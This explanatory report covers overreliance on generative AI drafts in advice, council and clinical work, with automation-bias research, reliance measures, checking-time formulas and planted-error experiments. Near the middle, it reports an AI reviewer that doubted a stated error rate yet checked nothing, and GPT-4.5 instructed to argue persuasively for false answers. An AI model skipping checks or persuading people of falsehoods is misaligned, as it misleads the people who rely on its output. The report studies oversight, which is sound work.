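# Overreliance on generative AI in staff work: the evidence, the harm in advice and care, and the safeguards

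## What overreliance on generative AI is and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Staff in offices, advice agencies, hospitals and social care now use it to draft letters, summarise records and write up conversations. Some of its output is wrong, and overreliance means accepting that output or handing AI a decision it should not make. This can happen in ordinary work, such as when a debt adviser uses AI to write a letter after a phone call.

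At National Debtline, a British advice service, that letter is a "confirmation of advice", which sets out what the client should do next. Money Advice Trust, the charity behind the service, wanted to replace standard templates with letters that reflect each client's conversation. It gave an AI model call transcripts and client records, together with a "gold standard" letter and the relevant quality standards, then ran two pilots in which advisers rated the drafts (*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, 2026). *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), from the UK ministry responsible for local government, describes an AI transcription tool for councils that records a conversation and drafts the case notes, which an officer then reviews and edits. Hospitals often call such a tool an AI scribe.

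Mistakes can enter AI-written text at several stages. For example, a client may say on the phone that she can spare £15 a month for her rent arrears, and the adviser may tell her to return a court form by 14 March. The transcription may turn fifteen into fifty. The client record may still hold last year's rent. The AI may leave out the deadline, or add a paragraph about a grant that nobody mentioned. Some mistakes are made before the speech reaches the software. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted medical consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes and played the recordings to two AI transcription tools. One tool's notes contained 11 of the mistakes and the other's contained 12. In one scene the patient said that he did not hear well, the interpreter left this out, and one tool's note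 recorded "no other hearing problems". Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an interpreter's mistake can end up in the notes.

The adviser is best placed to catch mistakes in the draft because they heard the call and know the rules. A manager who sees only the finished letter might spot advice that breaks a rule but cannot tell that a deadline is missing. The client knows what she can afford, but she rang because she did not know what to do about the court. If the adviser approves the draft without correcting a mistake, it becomes an escaped error, meaning one that is still there when the letter goes out.

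### How a language model writes, and how its text goes wrong

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, builds text piece by piece. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Training on an enormous body of text sets those probabilities. A model learns spelling, grammar and the layout of a formal letter very well because they recur in millions of documents, but a person's date of birth follows no pattern it could learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and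 nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

Polished wording is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, because a model can state a wrong sum as fluently as a right one. Giving the model the facts, for example in a call transcript, does not remove the problem, since Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the outside world from errors that contradict the text the user supplied.

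Sorting errors by their effect on the record helps staff who have to check a draft. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* with 31 doctors at a Californian health system, who assessed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics in 2024.

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement, source or event that the AI made up. The doctors found at least one in 11.5% of notes. One example from the pilot is an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan. An omission is something important in the source material that the AI's text leaves out, such as a scan the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common fault, found in 18% of notes, although the doctors counted anything they would have included themselves, which is partly a matter of preference. A distortion misstates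 something real, as when one note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The closest category in the pilot, real information that the AI misattributed or included by accident, appeared in 9.3% of notes.

In health care, an omission, such as a missing drug warning, can do as much damage as a fabrication. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same point. In the Californian pilot, doctors judged that 5.3% of notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, and these errors included both omissions and fabrications.

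Slant is wording, content or a recommendation that treats a group of people better or worse than the facts justify. It is harder to see because a doctor reading one patient's note cannot tell what the AI would have written about a different patient with the same complaint. The doctors reported slant in only 4 of the 356 notes, but much of it shows up only when someone compares many drafts.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

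*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An adviser may distrust the software and still approve its letters because twelve more are waiting. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. It causes problems too, because the adviser rewrites a sound letter or replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

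Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Some score only the final decision and accept that someone who approves every draft unread will count as relying appropriately whenever the draft is right. Others want evidence that the person could tell good output from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the first approach, ten used the second, and two used a third.

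The study of overreliance is older than LLMs, and one of its central ideas comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the aircraft, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, began to study what this did to pilots. They called the problem automation bias: the tendency to follow an automated suggestion in place of one's own search and judgement. The term was in use by the time of Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). In a later study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, the definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it, or in spite of evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. (An omission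 in a draft is a gap in the text; an omission error is the reader's failure to notice something. The one often leads to the other.)

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured overreliance on a computer aid. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that called for a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were fully reliable. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

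Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. It gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve, a loss that the totals alone would not show.

### Measures of reliance

To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. The usual way is to plant the errors, that is, to put mistakes into AI output on purpose and see whether people catch them. Two plain measures follow, each with its own denominator:

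- The share of wrong advice accepted is the number of wrong outputs a person accepts, divided by all the wrong outputs they saw. This is the rate of overreliance, and what is left over is the catch rate.
- The share of right advice rejected is the number of right outputs a person rejects, divided by all the right outputs they saw. This is the rate of underreliance.

Many experiments add a step in which the participant answers alone before seeing the AI's answer and giving a final one. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which is how often the person changed to the AI's answer when the two initially disagreed. This excludes cases where the two would have agreed anyway, but it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two separate measures. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they were wrong and the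 AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A group can do well on one and badly on the other, although the doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) scored about 64% on both.

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the denominators differ. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This strict test leaves out people who never formed a view of their own, as is normal when someone is handed a finished draft.

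When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If an adviser thinks a client can afford £100 a month, the AI suggests £200 and the adviser settles on £130, the weight is 30/100, or 0.3. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move about this far towards advice. Zero means the advice changed nothing, one means the adviser adopted it in full, and a negative value means the adviser moved away from it. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes unstable when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. For example, a first estimate of £198, advice of £200 and a final figure of £190 give a weight of −4. Raees and Papangelis print the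 formula with the numerator and denominator swapped in their appendix. A high weight is not in itself overreliance, because if £200 was the right figure, the adviser should have moved further.

### A hundred drafts, ten of them wrong

Most organisations have none of these measures, but they can easily count how often staff approve the AI's drafts. An invented example shows the problem with that count. An AI drafts 100 letters, 90 right and 10 wrong, and three advisers each review all 100.

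| | Approves all unread | Skims | Checks against the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts approved (of 90) | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Wrong drafts approved (of 10) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Wrong drafts caught | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Right drafts rejected | 0% | 2% | 6% |

Eight of the skimmer's clients received a wrong letter, even though a 96% agreement rate seems to indicate a good tool in competent hands. Overall accuracy is not much more helpful. The skimmer scores 90%, the same as someone who approved every letter unread, because the two errors caught are offset by two good letters rejected. The careful adviser has the lowest agreement rate of the three and lets one error through.

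If ten of 100 draft letters are wrong, a reader who judges every draft correctly will agree with the AI 90% of the time. A higher agreement rate means that the reader has accepted at least one wrong draft. In a live service, nobody knows how many drafts are wrong, so measuring the share of errors that staff catch requires planting errors or having a second person compare a sample of letters with the recordings.

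The example also oversimplifies slightly by treating each letter as either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures fit LLM text badly for this reason. A reader may keep three paragraphs, correct a figure in the fourth and never notice that the deadline is missing. They suggest measuring how much of the text people change, and at what level, from single words to whole topics. This measures effort better than vigilance, since an adviser can fix ten commas and leave the wrong sum. Researchers can also watch people work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people using an LLM that contained planted misinformation, in which those who overrelied most tended to paste in whole paragraphs and to skip reading the task first.

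### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a sensible person might stop checking AI answers, and predict when, but it can't measure how often this happens. Controlled experiments can measure how often people accept wrong answers, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, but their realism is limited. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online participants and about seven used a simulated AI. Errors also tend to be far more common than in an office. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), three of the six answers each participant received were wrong. It is doubtful that an acceptance rate from such an experiment would hold in a service where one letter in twenty is wrong.

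Tests for bias often leave out the staff. A researcher submits the same case repeatedly, changing only the person's name, sex or ethnicity, and compares the results. This isolates bias in the output very well, but it does not measure whether a caseworker would have corrected it.

Studies of tools in use, by contrast, observe real staff and real clients but seldom have correct answers to check against. In the Californian pilot, volunteers judged their own notes, covering 356 of 7,545, so any error the doctor overlooked was not counted. Asking people whether they checked is even less reliable. Mosier and colleagues found that aircraft pilots describing their decisions afterwards "remembered" signals that had never been there.

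Documented failures show that a harm can happen and often how it happened, but they are a poor guide to its frequency because someone has to notice and report each failure. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of them over the past decade, though this result depends on who was reporting.

Studies of how AI use affects skill need to follow people over time and compare similar groups, since people who rely heavily on AI may have differed from their colleagues to begin with. Trials of safeguards can show that a warning or a forced pause changed what people did that day, but the effect of a warning may not last, because few staff will read it as carefully after seeing it many times.

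## Why errors get past the reader, and how much checking is worth doing

An adviser who skims 100 draft letters and catches only two of the ten wrong ones may be short of time, too impressed by good prose, or no longer expecting to find errors. Psychologists and economists have studied each explanation, though seldom in offices. The explanations overlap, but they have different implications for which errors are missed and when, so an organisation that assumes the wrong explanation may pay for a safeguard that does nothing.

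### The effort of checking

An adviser can approve a confirmation of advice with one click, but checking it properly means searching the transcript or replaying part of the call. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, which would make overreliance partly a choice. In its five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

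On this account, errors get past the reader most often where the source is slow to search, where catching an error earns nothing, and where the tool is usually right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) observed something close to the last of these in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true and showed them a probability estimate from GPT-4o, a leading LLM in 2024. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it rated it 50% likely to be true. Part of this gap may arise because statements the AI is sure about are slightly easier for people too. Yet in a second round, people judged about 72% of statements correctly with the estimate and 69% without it, and they would have done better still on the confident cases by following the AI. Saving effort was often sensible there because people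 could use the estimate to decide when to look harder, but a draft letter usually comes without one.

Employers can pay reviewers to check AI output more carefully, but the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises the model behind this result, by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In the model, reviewers have to spend effort on output that is almost always correct, and keeping them vigilant can become so expensive that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable tool.

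### Fluent text and the pull of a draft

People also tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged true and false statements in black or yellow ink on white. They rated the yellow statements true at about chance level and the black ones true more often, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people learn from experience to associate easy processing with truth. LLM text is fluent whether it is right or wrong, so how easily it reads doesn't indicate whether it is accurate.

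Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimate the accuracy of LLM answers, and that longer explanations raise their confidence even when the extra length adds no accuracy. If fluency is the main reason errors get past readers, staff are likely to check a clumsy draft more closely than a polished one with the same mistakes, and giving them more time will not help much, because they already believe what they have read.

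A draft also gives its reader a starting point, and people adjust too little from starting points, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that editors of machine translations risk accepting flawed text or changing it lightly when it needs rebuilding. Anchored readers would likely fix small faults in a letter but leave it built around the wrong debt. Omissions would be especially likely to survive, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to think of a missing deadline.

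In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On average, they changed the AI's text less. They may have anchored on the AI's wording, or its text may have needed less work. Researchers with doctorates changed the AI's text more than the human text, whereas experience with AI tools made no significant difference. Knowing how the finished text should look may therefore protect people better than knowing the software.

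### Rare errors

Radiologists and baggage screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they usually are in both jobs. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

The effect appears in real clinics too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the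 clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the setting changed as well as the prevalence, but one would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target hardly changes. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Feedback after every case increased the demand for evidence further, presumably because it repeatedly confirmed there was nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the average effect is probably too high.

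Boredom may explain many of the errors that readers miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them at intervals whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare, although the researchers think that rarity also has some direct effect. This fits Mackworth's laboratory studies from 1948 onward, which showed that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they keep watch, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. If the same is true of checking drafts, readers will check the last letter of the afternoon less well than the first.

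Adding readers does not necessarily reduce the number of missed errors, because readers share the tendency to overlook rare ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this low-prevalence effect in the pooled judgements of crowds as well as in individuals. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more judgements did not reduce the miss rate.

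Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, which is a different task from reading a letter against a transcript. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people who monitor automated systems also catch more failures when the system fails more often. If the effect carries over to text, readers will miss a larger share of the errors from a tool that is wrong once in 100 letters than from one that is wrong every other time. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong would then overstate how careful people are at work.

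### How long to check

A missed error does not prove that someone checked too little. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) points out that nobody can call a person overreliant without first defining how much checking would be best. It also questions whether finding one faulty chocolate bar in several hundred is worth much effort. Catching a wrong court deadline is worth more, but how much more is unclear.

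Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a way to work it out, adapting formulas that B. O. Koopman developed in the 1940s and 1950s for finding hidden targets. The model has five quantities:

- *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes the worker spends checking a draft.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
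- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once found.
- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever spends them.

The chance of finding an error that is present is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

If κ is 5 minutes for a client letter, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen minutes finds 95%, so each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

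At the start, a minute of checking has roughly a 1/κ chance of turning up an error that is there. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, the later cost less the repair. Since only a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes on average, and checking is worth starting only if that comes to more than the minute it takes. The break-even error rate, which Lijo writes as *q*† ("q-dagger"), is therefore

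$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

If a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600, or ten hours, the threshold is 5/590, about 0.85%. Above it, the worker should carry on until another minute of checking no longer pays for itself, which happens after

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right)$$

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10% of drafts wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. The formulas give these results for better and worse tools, leaving aside the time it takes to produce the draft:

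| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Letters sent with an error | Total minutes per letter, with repairs and later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 22.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 |

The third column hardly changes because a worker who checks for the best length of time stops when the chance that a letter still contains an error has fallen to 0.85%. A better model therefore lets them stop sooner but doesn't reduce the errors left in the letters, until its own error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops being worthwhile.

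Making drafts easier to check improves quality. Suppose the software links each figure in the letter to the moment in the call when the client gave it, and this halves the average time to find an error to 2.5 minutes. If 10% of drafts still contain an error, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the share of letters sent with an error falls to 0.42%. Halving the tool's error rate instead would cut the best checking time by about three and a half minutes but wouldn't change the share of letters sent with an error.

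### The price of trusting the tool too much

These calculations assume that the adviser knows the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the adviser believes only 1% are. The formula then recommends 50 seconds of checking, and 8.5% of letters go out with an error. The adviser appears to save about 12 minutes a letter, but when the time spent on errors later is included, each letter takes 33.5 minutes more than it would have with the right amount of checking. An adviser who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses the full 33.5 minutes only when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong. If 5% were wrong, that adviser would not check at all and would lose about 16 minutes a letter.

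It is better to be too suspicious of the tool than too trusting, because the loss is smaller. An adviser who thinks the tool is ten times worse than it really is will spend 24 minutes checking each letter and lose about 7 minutes on each.

An organisation needs evidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong before it can safely stop checking. If exactly 0.85% were wrong, 352 drafts in a row would be correct only 5% of the time, so Lijo's rule requires about 352 audited drafts of the same kind, all without errors. The auditors also have to be more thorough than the adviser, because a 12-minute check misses about one error in twelve.

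*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a different model, in which a worker divides limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. A better AI raises total performance if the worker judges it correctly, but if the worker overrates it, a better AI can lower total performance over some range, because the worker's reduced effort outweighs the improvement in the AI.

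### How well the model fits real checking

Lijo's only experiment was on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, checked short briefs that each had nine figures from company accounts. Some of the briefs contained a planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the model looked up either nothing or all nine figures. In another test, 30% of briefs were wrong but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3%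 figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This supports the claim that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, at least for a machine whose instructions include its costs. It is not direct evidence about people, and it did not test whether better tools leave the share of escaped errors unchanged or whether easier checking lowers it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested easier checking with people, using a display that showed what a task required and what the AI had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They may have used the display to save time and stopped looking too soon.

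The model also allows only one error per draft, but real notes and letters can have several. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* describes how finding one target can make people more likely to miss a second. An adviser who corrects the rent figure may feel that they have finished checking the letter.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that κ, the average time to find an error, stays fixed when errors become rare. Research on low prevalence gives good reason to doubt this, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can therefore take more effort to check, not less. In an invented example, a new version of the tool cuts wrong drafts from 10% to 2%, but because errors are rarer, the average time to find one doubles to 10 minutes. The threshold and the share of letters sent with an error then both rise to 1.7%, so the new version saves time overall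 but harms twice as many clients. κ also depends on who is checking. A manager who never heard the call can't find a missing deadline, however long they spend on the letter.

Few organisations know how much time they lose to each escaped error. Lijo suggests calculating a break-even point instead, by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors that escape per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks saves time overall only if each escaped error wastes less than 600 minutes. For management consultants working on a task that the AI handled badly, the break-even point was about 48 minutes.

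How much checking is worth doing still depends on whose time is counted. If a client misses a court date because of an error in a letter, she bears most of the harm, and the adviser may never hear of it. If the adviser counts only the 40 minutes it would take to answer a complaint, the threshold error rate for checking rises to about 17%. With 10% of drafts wrong, the adviser then saves the most time by not checking at all, and 100 of every 1,000 letters go out wrong. If the organisation instead counts the harm to the client as 6,000 minutes, the same formulas give 24 minutes of checking per letter and about 3,600 clean audits before anyone stops checking.

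## Experiments in which people are given wrong AI answers

In the main experiments with planted wrong AI answers, people often accepted them and were less accurate than people were without AI. Formulas for how long an adviser should spend checking a letter can't predict what people do when an answer is wrong and nobody has warned them.

### Puzzles with a chatbot available

Psychologists use a set of puzzles called the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people question an answer that comes easily. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20.

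Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles of this type to 1,372 people in three experiments. They filed their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants made 9,593 attempts at a puzzle in total. Most participants could open a chat window with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. About half its answers were wrong.

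In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use the chatbot. They got 71.0% right when its answer was right, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When people opened the chat and received a wrong answer, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles.

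Even so, the chatbot helped on balance. If it was wrong exactly half the time, the two figures average 51%, about five points better than working alone. At these rates, people would have been better off without the chatbot only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) similarly argues that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But these participants failed more than half the puzzles alone, so a wrong answer often made no difference to their results. Wrong answers could do much more harm to the work of an adviser who would otherwise write 19 letters out of 20 correctly.

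People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for people working alone. Those given more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle. It averaged 82% with the chatbot available and 78% without it. People were more often right when they felt more confident, but their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

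### How often people accepted the wrong answers

Reports of this work give two rates at which people accepted wrong answers, 73% and 80%, and both are correct. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer adopted it 79.8% of the time. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments, including a group that received pay and feedback and accepted fewer wrong answers. In the rest of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer and either solved the puzzle (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

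The 73% and 80% figures leave out puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. With those included, people in the first experiment adopted about 42% of the wrong answers available to them. The 42% figure better fits an office where staff can choose whether to ask a chatbot. Staff don't have that choice when a tool drafts every letter, so 73% or 80% is the closer comparison there, although people in the experiments may have opened the chat mainly for puzzles they found hard.

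These rates also overstate how many errors the chatbot caused. It gave the wrong answers that people tend to reach without help, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Because participants did not record an answer before opening the chat, someone who had already settled on 10 cents counts the same as someone who would have worked out 5 cents, and the switch fraction can't be calculated. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

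The same gap in the data weakens the theory that Shaw and Nave build on the results. They add AI as a System 3 to Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2, and they call adopting its answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast this with offloading, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning. In the pooled analysis, they count every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender and every one that a person rejected and corrected as offloading. But someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as surrendering. The results show that people accepted wrong answers, but they can't show how much people thought first, or whether surrender differs from automation bias.

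### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw says that participants needed only "that little bit of verification" to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If people don't check because checking takes effort, time pressure should increase overreliance and rewards should reduce it.

A time limit made people less accurate on their own, but it did not clearly make them more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit. Without the chatbot, people with the limit were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those without it. When people opened the chat and received a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

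The chatbot made the largest difference to people who used it at least twice. Under the time limit, they solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, far more than people solved alone with no time limit. They solved 12.1% when it was wrong, though part of that low score may be because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Staff in a busy office would have the same reasons to want such a tool and would be just as exposed to its mistakes.

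Rewards combined with feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received in the chat, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

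Even people given pay and feedback did considerably worse when the chatbot was wrong. They were right 64.2% of the time on puzzles without the chatbot, but 45.5% of the time when it was available and wrong, a loss of 19 percentage points. People without pay and feedback lost 12 points, falling from 42.4% to 30.7%. Pay and feedback raised accuracy in every condition, but they raised it most when people worked alone, so accuracy had further to fall when the chatbot was wrong.

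### Advisers with a track record

Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without paying for accuracy. In four experiments, people answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

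In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, true or false. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

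The third experiment is the most useful for measuring overreliance. Its 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback, and the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser then argued for a wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct one. This experiment had no half-right adviser, and some students saw a single line naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation.

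| Students who switched to the wrong answer | After four right answers from the adviser | After four wrong answers from the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, there was no reliable difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, since each conversation group had only about 50 students.

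Feedback on the adviser's record changed how often students switched to its answer. Students who knew that it had been wrong four times switched 21% of the time instead of 48%. Students who knew that it had been right four times switched 67% of the time instead of 38%, even though they had been almost certain of their own answer. The second result is more worrying for an office with a good tool, because feedback would mostly show staff that the drafts were fine, and they might then accept the occasional bad one more readily. Feedback had a similar effect in the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues reviewed.

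Most people switched to the adviser's answer when they were unsure of their own. The first two experiments tested this with the question each participant felt least confident about. Without feedback, 90% switched to the answer of an adviser that had always been right, 88% to that of one that had been right half the time, and 89% to that of one that had always been wrong. With feedback, the figures were 95%, 80% and 61%, even though participants rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. The adviser's last answer was correct for about half the participants, so these percentages include people who followed correct advice as well as people who followed wrong advice.

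People noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI adviser persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a staff member who corrects mistakes in three AI-drafted letters would not necessarily read the fourth more sceptically.

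Few workplaces can give feedback as prompt and certain as this experiment did. As Jones and colleagues point out, people usually consult AI about things they do not know, and the outcome may arrive months later and have several possible causes. If a debt client loses her home, the letter may have given the wrong deadline, or she may have been unable to pay even with the right one.

### AI and human advisers compared

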